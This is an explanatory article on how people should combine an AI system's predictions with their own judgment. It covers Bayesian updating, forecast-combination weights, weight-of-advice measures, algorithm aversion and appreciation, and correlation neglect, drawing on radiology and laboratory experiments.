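# Whether human decision-makers give AI predictions the right weight

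## What the correct weight on an AI prediction is

Radiologists, judges and fact-checkers often see an AI system's prediction when making decisions. The prediction may be a probability, such as the chance that a patient has pneumonia, or a quantity, such as a firm's sales next month. The decision-maker usually has their own view, based on evidence that partly overlaps with the AI's, and must decide how far to move it toward the prediction. Economists, psychologists and medical researchers study how well people do this.

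Researchers compare people's beliefs with the Bayesian benchmark, the belief someone would reach by combining all the available evidence correctly. People show automation neglect if they give the AI's evidence less weight, relative to their own, than the benchmark does, and automation bias if they give it more. Experiments have found neglect in particular. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that participants kept some weight on their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. But calling this neglect or bias assumes that there is a correct weight, and no single weight is correct for every expert and every AI.

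### One case and two signals

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) base their experiment with 227 professional radiologists on a simple model of a radiologist's work. Each case is either positive or negative: the patient has the disease or does not. The radiologist has two signals about the case. One is all the evidence they have gathered, summed up as a probability, and the other is the AI's output. They must then choose between acting, for example by ordering a follow-up, and leaving the case alone.

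Before either signal arrives there is a prior, the share of cases of this kind that turn out positive. A signal shifts the prior by its likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing that signal in a positive case divided by the probability of seeing it in a negative one. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then reads:

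odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior odds are even, 1:1. An expert who arrives at 75% holds odds of 3:1, so their evidence was three times as likely to turn up in a positive case as in a negative one, a likelihood ratio of 3. An AI output of 90% means odds of 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the two signals are independent within each kind of case, positive or negative, the chance of getting both is the product of their separate chances, so the likelihood ratios multiply. The combined odds are 27:1, a probability of about 96%.

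Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) because it turns this multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, 1.10 for the expert plus 2.20 for the AI makes 3.30. Evidence of a given strength always changes the log-odds by the same amount, but how much it changes the probability depends on the starting point. For example, a likelihood ratio of 9 raises a probability of 50% to 90%, but raises one of 90% only to about 99%.

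"Independent" here means independent given the truth. A good expert and a good AI will often agree because both track the disease. Their readings are not independent in this sense if, among patients who all have the disease (or all lack it), a high reading from the expert still tends to go with a high reading from the AI.

An expert who combines their own estimate with an AI's must also count the prior only once. Where 10% of patients have a disease, the prior odds are 1:9. If the expert and the AI each put a patient's probability at 50%, each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. If their evidence is independent, combining it brings the odds to 9:1, or 90%. Averaging the two probabilities would give 50%.

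### Overlapping evidence and contextual information

With the even prior again, if the AI's 90% already reflects everything the expert saw, and more, the right answer stays at 90%. The expert's 3:1 is then part of the AI's 9:1, and multiplying by it would count the same evidence twice. If the expert instead saw everything that went into the AI's output, plus something else, and read it all properly, the right answer would be 75%. So the same two numbers can call for a final belief of 75%, 90% or 96%, and you can't tell which from the numbers alone.

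In all these cases, the correct log-odds are the expert's own log-odds plus the log-likelihood ratio of the AI's output, calculated among cases where the expert's signal is the same. Agarwal and colleagues build their benchmark this way. If the AI's evidence is independent of the expert's, the expert's odds of 3:1 rise by the full factor of 9. If the AI's output already includes the expert's evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 3. If it contains nothing new to the expert, they stay at 3:1.

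Radiology falls between these extremes. The radiologist and the AI read the same X-ray, so much of their information overlaps, but the radiologist often knows things about the patient that the AI doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes blood, and therefore cancer, more likely. The AI in their experiment, a neural network called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients and used no clinical history, vital signs or laboratory results. The judgment of a radiologist who has that information may deserve some weight even if the AI is more accurate overall.

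All of this takes the stated probabilities at face value, which is right only if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the cases given a 90% probability turn out positive. If only 75% of the cases that an AI puts at 90% are positive, its output should be treated as odds of 3:1. When that is combined with an independent expert at 3:1, the resulting probability is 90%, not 96%. The remedy is to replace each stated probability with the share of cases given that probability that turned out positive. Agarwal and colleagues made this correction to their radiologists' reports as a check, and the pattern of their results held. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be uninformative, as when a forecaster gives every patient the 10% base rate.

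### Two numerical forecasts

For an estimate of a quantity, such as sales or a house price, there is a formula for the correct weight. Let s_h be the spread (standard deviation) of the human's errors, s_a the spread of the AI's errors and r the correlation between them. Assume that both forecasts are unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero; anyone who knows of a constant bias can subtract it first. If the AI's forecast gets weight w and the human's gets 1 − w, the error of the combination has the variance

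w²·s_a² + (1 − w)²·s_h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

As a function of w this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight at the bottom:

w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a)

*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) credits this result to the economists Bates and Granger, who derived it in 1969. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reports that most forecasters trace the start of the field to that study and to Reid's work from about the same time.

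Suppose the human's errors have a spread of 10 and the AI's errors have a spread of 5. The correct weights then depend on the correlation between their errors as follows.

| Error correlation r | Weight on the AI | Weight on the human | Spread of the combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 4.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | −0.18 | 4.81 |

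If the human's errors are twice as large as the AI's but unrelated to them, the human's estimate should still get a fifth of the weight, because some of the human's errors cancel some of the AI's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the human's estimate should get no weight. The correlation would be 0.5 if the human's estimate were the AI's estimate plus unrelated noise, and Radchenko and colleagues show that the noisier forecast should get no weight in that case. More generally, the better forecast should get a weight of exactly 1 when the correlation equals the smaller spread of errors divided by the larger, here 5/10.

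The human's weight in the last row is negative because, when errors are this closely related, the human and the AI tend to miss on the same side, and the human tends to miss by more. If the AI's estimate is 100 and the human's is 110, both are probably too high, and the best estimate is about 98. Radchenko and colleagues warn that when forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate, a small mistake about the spreads or the correlation changes the weights a great deal.

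The right weight therefore depends on both accuracy and overlap. Someone who knows only that the AI's errors are half the size of the expert's cannot tell whether the expert's opinion should count for a fifth or for nothing. However, *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, points out that two equally accurate forecasts should each get half the weight, whatever their overlap. Overlap then affects only how much averaging helps. Averaging two such forecasts cuts the spread of the error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by less than 3% if they correlate at 0.9.

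With the correct weights, a combination of two forecasts is never less accurate than the better of the two. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, prove this for weights that are known and fixed, and show that the guarantee can fail when someone has to estimate the weights from data. This is one reason plain averages often do so well.

A weighted average of two forecasts usually lies between them, whereas the independent probabilities of 75% and 90% combined to something higher than both. This is because each probability reflects how far some evidence has moved a belief from a shared prior, and independent moves in the same direction add up. An unbiased forecast instead estimates the quantity directly, and combining two of them helps cancel their errors.

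### From belief to decision

A correct belief does not yet settle what to do. If the probability of disease is p, ordering a follow-up risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing risks a miss, at an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

A radiologist who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm should order a follow-up whenever the probability of disease exceeds 20% (odds of 1:4). A colleague who considers them equally bad should order one only when it exceeds 50%. If both put a patient's probability at 30%, the first should order the follow-up and the second should not.

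A decision against the AI's recommendation is weak evidence that the person distrusts its prediction, since they may accept the probability but weigh the costs differently. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked their radiologists for a probability on a slider and, separately, for a yes-or-no recommendation on treatment or follow-up. The threshold also determines when advice has practical value. For the radiologist who acts at 20%, a prediction that raises the belief from 75% to 96% does not change the decision.

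### Why extra information cannot hurt a Bayesian

Suppose 100 patients look alike to an expert, who correctly believes that 30 of them are ill. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 4, so the expert should follow up patients whose chance of being ill is above 20%. Without further information, the expert follows up all 100, and the 70 false alarms give a total loss of 70. Now an AI flags 27 of the 30 ill patients and 14 of the 70 healthy ones. Only 3 of the 59 unflagged patients are ill, about 5%, so the expert doesn't follow them up, and the 3 misses give a loss of 12. The expert still follows up the 41 flagged patients, and the 14 false alarms among them give a loss of 14. The total loss falls from 70 to 26.

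With a worse AI the saving would shrink, but the total could not rise above 70, because the expert can still follow up everyone in both groups and would do otherwise only where that lowers the total. The philosopher and statistician I. J. Good published a general proof of this result in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets it out step by step. Someone who looks at an observation before deciding can pick the best action for each possible result, while someone who decides without looking must pick one action for all of them. The sum of the separate best values is at least as large as the best value that any single action can reach. Torsell traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

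The proof assumes that the information is free, so time spent reading a prediction counts against it. It also assumes that the person holds definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs. Even when both assumptions are met, the guarantee holds only on average. In the example, three ill patients lost a follow-up they would otherwise have had, but the expert made no mistake in letting them go, since nothing distinguished them from the healthy patients in their group.

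Harm also has to be measured by how much each kind of error matters to the person, because a count of errors can mislead. Suppose that only 15 of the 100 patients are ill, and that each miss is a loss of 4 and each false alarm a loss of 1. The same expert would then follow up no one and miss all 15, for a total loss of 60. If an AI flags 30 patients, 10 of whom are ill, and the expert follows up those 30, there are 20 false alarms and 5 misses. The number of errors rises to 25, but the loss falls to 40.

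Good's proof measures value by the person's own probabilities, so its guarantee holds for real patients only if those probabilities are correct. In the earlier group with 30 ill patients, the AI might catch only 10 of them while the expert believes it catches 27. Of the 76 patients without a flag, 20 would then be ill, or 26%. An expert who knew this would follow them up, for a total loss of 70, as before. The mistaken expert doesn't follow them up and loses 80 from the misses and 14 from the false alarms, 94 in total, and would have done better without the AI.

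If free advice makes an expert's decisions worse on average, that is therefore evidence of an error, provided the harm appears across all cases or within a group the expert could have identified from the available signals. Agarwal and colleagues apply this test to radiologists, who did worse with the AI when its prediction was uncertain. The researchers consider this incompatible with Bayesian updating from correct beliefs. They leave open whether the radiologists combined the evidence incorrectly or combined it correctly but misunderstood how the AI's predictions behave.

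## How the weight people give to advice is measured

Researchers measure how much weight people give to advice by comparing what people believe with and without it. When free advice makes decisions worse, something has gone wrong, but the harm doesn't show how much weight the person gave the advice.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists mostly use judge-advisor experiments. A participant, the judge, estimates a quantity, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the judge moves:

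weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who first estimates that an orange has 100 calories, hears 60 and settles on 88 has moved 12 of the 40 calories, a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, quote the usual summary that people move about 30% of the way. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, reports an average weight of 0.32 for advisors whose description suggests low quality, 0.37 for neutral descriptions and 0.48 for high quality. For AI advice, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists,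 cites a mean weight of about 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI tool.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called this tendency to favour one's own opinion egocentric discounting, and Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review of the advice literature treats it as well established. Some discounting is reasonable. *Receiving other people's advice* reports that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, as they should if they know more than the advisor. But discounting an equally accurate advisor is a mistake. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) describe another pattern that is hard to justify, in which the total weight people give to several other opinions hardly depends on how many there are.

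*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tests whether people combine estimates differently when one of them is their own. Participants who combined two other people's estimates tended to average them, while participants who revised their own estimate often ignored the advice, although both received identical feedback about past accuracy. The study tested whether this happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's, or because they believe they are better judges. Neither explanation adequately accounted for the result.

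An average weight of 0.3 can also come from very different behaviour. Soll and Larrick argued in 2009 that many people choose one of the two estimates instead of averaging them. Suppose the judge's and the advisor's errors are unrelated and both have a spread of 10. If everyone gives the advice a weight of 0.3, the spread of the final errors falls to 7.6, not far above the 7.1 that equal weights would give. If 70% of people ignore the advice and 30% adopt it, the average weight is still 0.3, but everyone relies on a single estimate and the spread stays at 10.

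*Learning from an Unknown DGP* shows how uneven responses to an AI can be. Its 377 participants each looked at 160 photographs and stated the probability that the person shown was over 21. After each answer, they saw an AI recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could revise their answer. They left 78.6% of their answers unchanged. Across all answers, the average move toward the recommendation was 7 percentage points, which implies an average of about 33 points when they did make a change. Most participants changed some answers and kept others, with 80.1% moving in some rounds but fewer than half, and only 8.5% never moving.

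The weight of advice becomes unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the two are equal, the formula divides by zero, and if they are nearly equal, a small revision can produce a large weight. Suppose the advice is 100 in two rounds, and a judge goes from 98 to 101 in one and from 60 to 70 in the other. The weights are 1.5 and 0.25, with an average of 0.88, even though the judge moved only a quarter of the way to the advice when the first estimate was far from it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average that drops rounds in which the first estimate and the advice are less than five units apart, and limits the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. Its main estimate instead fits one weight to all rounds by least squares, which makes each round count in proportion to the square of that gap and gives about 0.25 in the example.

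Cutting the ratios off at 1 can distort the measure, because a correct answer can lie beyond the advice. For example, an expert who starts at 75% and correctly moves to 96% after seeing an independent AI's prediction of 90% has a weight of advice of 1.4. The average weight also depends on how far the experimenter places the advice from people's first estimates. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* finds that this distance affects advice-taking in a more complex way than researchers had assumed.

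Advice can also affect a judge's certainty, which isn't captured by measuring only changes in their best guess. If an advisor gives exactly the judge's own figure, the judge has no reason to change it but may have good reason to feel more certain. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) therefore distinguishes revisions of the best guess from revisions of the whole range of values a person considers possible.

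### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

Experiments on algorithmic advice have produced two opposed findings, one of which researchers call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, a human make them, both or neither. The participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had watched the model, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

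Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that in several estimation and forecasting tasks, people relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Experts showed less of this preference than lay people. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines algorithm appreciation as this preference when the advice is identical and only its supposed source differs.

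Both findings can be true, because the experiments measured different things. Dietvorst and his co-authors recorded which of two forecasters participants chose, often after the participants had seen them perform. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved their own estimates toward a source whose errors they had not seen. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) lists other experiments that found neither aversion nor appreciation.

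Recent meta-analyses try to identify when people prefer AI advice and when they prefer human advice. According to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, people prefer AI where they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for personalised treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, by half a standard deviation on average. It also reports that the preference for AI is stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that distinguishes people who only evaluate advice from those who must choose whether to follow it, and reports a strong preference for human advice in the second group. Attitude surveys are therefore a poor guide to the weight people will give AI advice in practice.

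Neither algorithm appreciation nor algorithm aversion shows whether people give advice the right weight. Suppose an algorithm's advice deserves a weight of 0.8. People who give it 0.5, and give the same advice 0.35 when they think a person wrote it, show algorithm appreciation but underweight the algorithm. If a poor algorithm deserves 0.2 and people give it 0.4, they overweight it, even if they would have given a human 0.6 and so count as averse to algorithms. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 89 effects from 32 experiments, covers attempts to reduce aversion. Getting people to rely more on an algorithm is an improvement only if they gave it too little weight to begin with.

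### Grether's regression

To judge whether a weight is correct, the measurement has to include the Bayesian benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues use a regression that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. Each participant states a probability without the AI's output and another with it. The researcher converts both to log-odds and estimates b and d in

log-odds with the AI = b × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI's signal) + d × (log-odds from one's own signal)

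For a Bayesian, b and d both equal 1, provided the researcher calculates the AI's likelihood ratio among cases where the person's own signal is the same. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger. The table applies the rule to an expert who starts with a probability of 75% (odds of 3:1) and then sees an independent AI signal with a likelihood ratio of 9.

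| b | d | Final probability | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 96% | Bayesian updating |
| 0.5 | 1 | 90% | Automation neglect |
| 1.5 | 1 | 99% | Automation bias |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% | Both signals count too little, in the right proportion |

In the last row, the person gives the AI's evidence only half the weight they should, but doesn't favour either source. They stay too close to even odds, which is neither neglect nor bias. A low b is therefore evidence of automation neglect only if b is lower than d. When both are below one and b is lower, the person underweights all the evidence, and the AI's most. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* finds this pattern across 60,252 pairs of beliefs, with b at 0.51 and d at 0.78.

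These estimates depend on the likelihood ratio that the researcher assigns to the AI. In the photograph experiment, the AI answered "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. But because participants had already seen the photograph, a correct calculation would need those two rates among photographs that looked the same to the participant, and participants were not told those rates. The main estimates therefore treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what the participant saw. If overlap between the two halved the recommendation's log-likelihood ratio in every case, the same behaviour would give a b of about 1.0, above d, and would count as bias rather than neglect.

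A single b can also average overreaction and underreaction together. Participants who first put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less raised it from 2.5% to 31.8% on average after the AI recommended "over 21". With a likelihood ratio of 2.75, Bayes' rule would raise 2.5% to about 7%, and even 10% only to 23%. By that standard, people overreacted when the AI contradicted a confident belief, although the overall b indicates underreaction. Grether's rule cannot reproduce this pattern, because it implies that the change in probability shrinks toward zero as the first belief approaches certainty.

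Noise in reported beliefs also causes error. People who assess the same case twice rarely give exactly the same probability, so the first report measures their own signal imperfectly. Suppose that, across cases, a person's own log-odds and the AI's log-likelihood ratio each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5, and that reports of the person's own log-odds contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A perfect Bayesian would then appear to have a d of 0.75 and a b of 1.13, which looks like automation bias. The noise weakens the link between the reported first belief and the final one, which lowers d. Because the AI's signal is correlated with the person's true first belief, part of that belief's effect is attributed to the AI's signal, which raises b. Noise in the final reports is less harmful because, if it is unrelated to the two signals, it makes the estimates less precise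 but doesn't bias them.

This was a particular concern for Agarwal and colleagues because some of their radiologists read the same case with and without the AI in sessions at least two weeks apart. The gap made the radiologists less likely to repeat an earlier answer, but it also gave their reading time to change. The researchers therefore used other radiologists' reports on the same case as instruments, which means they relied only on the part of a radiologist's first report that the other reports could predict. Those other reports reflect what is visible in the case but not that radiologist's momentary slips.

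Reports of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so they need separate treatment. Agarwal and colleagues raised reports below 5% to 5% and lowered those above 95% to 95%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* sets the limits at 0.5% and 99.5%. A report of 0% enters the calculation as −2.9 under the first rule and −5.3 under the second, so the choice can matter where many people give extreme answers.

### A classifier as the benchmark

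For X-rays, the AI's likelihood ratio given what a radiologist has seen isn't known in advance, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated it from data. They used the probability the radiologist gave without the AI, together with the AI's prediction, to train a classifier to predict whether a patient had the condition. The classifier's output approximates what a Bayesian would believe after seeing both. If 90% of cases are positive when a radiologist says 75% and the AI predicts 90%, the AI's prediction multiplies the odds by 3, from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. Researchers can put that factor into Grether's regression or compare the classifier's probability directly with the one the radiologist gave after seeing the AI's prediction.

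The classifier used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. This let the researchers avoid assuming any particular form for the overlap between the two signals. They trained separate models for the conditions with and without clinical history, each on 7,625 observations. They divided the patients into 20 groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other 19, so that no model was tested on patients it had learned from. They used the same groups to choose the models' settings, which they acknowledge may make the models fit slightly too well.

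The benchmark depends on the radiologists' reports capturing everything in their own evidence that overlaps with the AI's, which a single probability may not do. Two radiologists can both say 60%, one because of a faint shadow that the AI also detects and the other because of a blurred image that misleads the AI. The AI's prediction should then change their beliefs by different amounts, but the classifier receives the same two numbers in both cases. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also trained versions that included the radiologist's reports and the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions.

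A classifier also needs a correct answer for every case. Here that was the average opinion of five specialist radiologists, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. In other settings the outcome is known only for some decisions. For example, re-arrest can be observed only for defendants who were released. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled cases, whereas the radiologists had seen only 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand. If they fall short of the benchmark, that shows the evidence supported a better answer, but they may not have had enough experience with this AI to find it.

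The classifier corrects for poor calibration automatically, but Grether's regression uses the radiologist's own log-odds uncorrected. When Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated the reports first, b rose from 0.26 to 0.60 and d fell from 0.88 to 0.64, leaving only a small gap between the two.

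## Treating overlapping information as independent

How much an AI's prediction should change someone's beliefs depends on how much of the evidence behind it they already have. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two sources that share information or errors as if they were independent. People can make this mistake whether they give the AI too much weight or too little, and it can move their beliefs in the wrong direction.

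### Why a human and an AI overlap

Humans and AI systems often work from the same material, such as an X-ray or, in fact-checking, an article. A blurred image or a false statement in the article can then mislead both. Agarwal and colleagues found clear signs of this overlap. Radiologists who hadn't seen the AI's predictions gave higher probabilities to the patients whom the AI rated higher. This held among patients with the condition and among those without it, so the two ratings were not independent given the truth.

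Training on human labels can add to the overlap. Suppose a model learns from the diagnoses of doctors who sometimes mistake a fold of skin on an X-ray for a collapsed lung. The model will tend to learn the mistake too. If a doctor then makes the same mistake and the AI agrees, the agreement is no evidence that the lung has collapsed. More labels from the same doctors wouldn't help, because they would repeat the error.

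Overlap makes an AI less useful even to someone who accounts for it perfectly, because less of the prediction is new to them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models a person who always assumes independence, and distinguishes this loss from the further loss caused by counting shared information twice. Without overlap, the assumption is correct and both losses are zero.

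### How double counting works

Suppose half the patients in a group are ill. One of them has a shadow on the X-ray that is three times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one, and a clinical history that is four times as likely in a healthy patient as in an ill one. The two findings are independent given whether the patient is ill. A radiologist who knows both multiplies even odds by 3 and by 1/4, which gives odds of illness of 3:4, or a probability of 43%. The AI uses only the X-ray and outputs a 75% probability of illness, or odds of 3:1.

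The AI's 75% reflects only the shadow, which the radiologist has already taken into account, so the right answer is still 43%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent multiplies 3:4 by 3 again and reaches 9:4, or 69%. Double counting can therefore reverse a correct conclusion, not just exaggerate it. Here, a patient who is probably healthy seems probably ill because the shadow, counted twice, outweighs the history, which the AI didn't have.

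*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) shows that a more capable AI can reduce the accuracy of a worker who ignores the overlap. In the example, a weaker AI might extract only part of the evidence in the shadow and give odds of 1.3:1. Double counting would then raise the radiologist's estimate from 43% to 49%, still correctly below 50%. With the stronger AI, the same radiologist's estimate rises to 69%.

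Assuming independence can do much less harm when the estimates are quantities. In the earlier case, the human's errors have a spread of 10 and the AI's have a spread of 5. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the AI should get all the weight, and the final error has a spread of 5.00. Someone who assumes independence gives the AI a weight of 0.8 and gets a spread of 5.29, which is only slightly worse. But they expect a spread of 4.47, so they are overconfident.

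### Enke and Zimmermann's experiment

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people double count information even when they know exactly how it overlaps. Participants, mostly University of Bonn students, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was right on average, with a spread of half the true number.

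One group of 47 people saw the four estimates directly. Another group of 47 saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The instructions explained that "intermediaries", also computers, calculated these averages. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could work out the other three estimates from A's estimate and the averages.

In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each of the last three numbers was the average of A's estimate, 12, and one of the other estimates. To answer correctly, they had to double each of these averages and subtract 12, which recovers 9, 10 and 0, and then average the four original estimates. Averaging the numbers on the screen gives 9.88, which is too high because all four include A's estimate.

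Enke and Zimmermann describe each answer by its naivety, which is 0 for the correct answer and 1 for the plain average of the four messages:

answer = average of the four estimates + 3/8 × naivety × (A's estimate − average of the other three)

People who completely ignore the overlap give A's estimate 5/8 of the weight instead of 1/4. Their answers are still right on average, since A's estimate is too high about as often as it is too low. But their answers move too much with A's estimate, and the spread of their errors is about a third larger than necessary.

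The median naivety was 0.68 in the group that saw averages and 0.05 in the group that saw the original estimates. When Enke and Zimmermann pooled these groups with others who played for triple the money, the answers differed in the predicted direction, by more than chance would explain, in nine of the ten tasks. In the task above, the median answers were 9.1 with overlap and 8 without. In another task, the medians were 30,277 with overlap and 38,886 without, where the best answer was 38,911 and full neglect would give 25,625. At normal stakes, neglect cost participants about €2.70 each, almost half their average earnings for accuracy.

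Misunderstood instructions probably do not explain the error. Before starting, participants had to calculate some of the intermediaries' averages and answer every control question correctly. They then had five minutes for each task. Tripling the stakes made participants spend longer on the tasks but left median naivety almost unchanged, at 0.65.

The median does not show how much participants differed. Most were close to either the correct answer or full neglect. People with better school grades and higher intelligence test scores showed less neglect. Using a statistical model with two types of participant, Enke and Zimmermann estimated that 17% had a naivety of 0.06 and 83% had a naivety of 0.79, although answers varied a great deal within the larger group.

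### What reduced the neglect

Enke and Zimmermann then changed the task in several ways to find out where people went wrong. The table gives the median naivety in each version with overlapping information.

| Version | What participants faced | Median naivety |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Four computers, three averages | 0.68 |
| Low complexity | Two computers, one average | 0.00 |
| Many stimuli | Two computers, three intermediaries | 0.25 |
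| Alternating | Tasks with and without overlap, in turn | 0.02 |
| Hint | A reminder to think about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Advice on method | Advice to work out the average of the computers' estimates | 0.00 |
| Market | Trading on the estimates, with feedback after each round | 0.69 |

With two computers and one average, the neglect disappeared, but the average on the screen was already the correct answer, so participants only had to copy it. In the version with many stimuli, they could still copy that average, but they also saw A's estimate twice and a mixture of three parts A to one part B. These extra messages contained no new information, yet they raised average naivety by 0.34. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people struggle mainly with noticing the overlap and seeing what to do about it, and less with the arithmetic.

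The alternating tasks, the hint and the advice on method support this conclusion because none of them made the calculation easier. The medians overstate how fully these remedies worked. Average naivety fell by 0.25 to 0.37, about half its level in the comparison groups, so some participants still double counted.

When the intermediaries multiplied B's, C's and D's estimates by 1.5, almost all participants corrected for it. In another version, where machines added a known constant to each average, participants typically subtracted it but then treated the averages as independent. They found it much easier to correct a distortion in a single number than to account for several numbers being linked.

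Experience in the market did not help much either, even though participants saw the true value and their own profits after every round and could watch what others bid. Prices were too high when A's estimate was high and too low when it was low.

The experiment doesn't show how often experts double count an AI's prediction. An expert with one AI has only two opinions to combine, and neglect of the overlap disappeared when participants had only two numbers. But participants could solve that task by copying one of the numbers, which an expert usually can't do. Experts also don't know which features of an image affected the AI's output, so even those who notice the overlap can't correct for it exactly. The participants also had no opinion of their own, whereas people often discount advice that conflicts with their first estimate.

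### Weaker and opposite effects

Other experiments have given mixed results. Enke and Zimmermann found signs of correlation neglect when people read real newspaper reports of a joint economic forecast and a separate forecast by a German institute that had contributed to the joint one. They also cite studies of people learning from one another. The results of several fit correlation neglect, but those of Corazzini and colleagues (2012), Möbius and colleagues (2013) and Weizsäcker (2010) fit it less well.

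Hossain and Okui (2024), in *Belief formation under signal correlation*, found that people consistently ignored correlation between signals and also misjudged how precise each signal was. Ignoring correlation would by itself lead people to overvalue correlated signals, however weak or strong the correlation, but the two errors together can have the opposite effect. In an earlier version of the work, they reported that participants gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but too little to weakly correlated ones.

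An expert who gives the AI's prediction too little weight may still be treating it as independent of their own information. Correlation neglect is most likely to cause overweighting when the expert's and the AI's information overlaps heavily, as when both judge the same image and little else.

### Several AIs with the same errors

When people ask several AI systems the same question, the systems may share errors with one another and with the people asking. Two products may run on the same model, and different models may have learned from much of the same text. These users are in a similar position to Enke and Zimmermann's participants, who received messages that all included A's estimate, but nobody tells the users how the answers overlap.

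Suppose the prior odds are even and three AIs each give a claim an 80% chance of being true. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64:1, or about 98%. If all three are the same model under different names, the probability is still 80%.

For numerical forecasts, a simple formula shows how little extra advisers may add. If n forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

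n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.8, three AIs are worth about 1.15 independent ones and ten are worth about 1.22. After the first AI or two, further agreement should hardly change anyone's mind.

The version of Enke and Zimmermann's experiment with many stimuli suggests that consulting more AI systems could increase double counting even when the extra systems add no information, though nobody in that experiment used an AI. Yaniv and colleagues described a habit that may limit the harm: people give other opinions about the same total weight however many there are. This is close to correct when the opinions come from ten copies of the same model.

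### When advice can make a decision worse

Agarwal and colleagues prove two results about when an AI's prediction can harm a decision. They use Grether's rule from the previous section, in which b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d the weight on one's own. The first result is that the AI never makes the expected result of a decision worse for people who allow correctly for the overlap and give their own evidence full weight (d = 1), but underweight the AI's (b below 1). This holds whatever the two signals are and however the person weighs false alarms against misses.

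Let h be the person's own log-odds, L the correct change in log-odds after seeing the AI's prediction, b the fraction of that change the person makes, and c the threshold for acting. Suppose the person would not act on their own evidence but does act after seeing the prediction. Then h is below c and h + b × L is above it, so L must be positive. Because b is less than 1, h + L is higher still, and a Bayesian would act too. The same argument works in reverse for someone whom the prediction persuades not to act. The person therefore misses some useful changes, but every decision they do change becomes the one a Bayesian would make.

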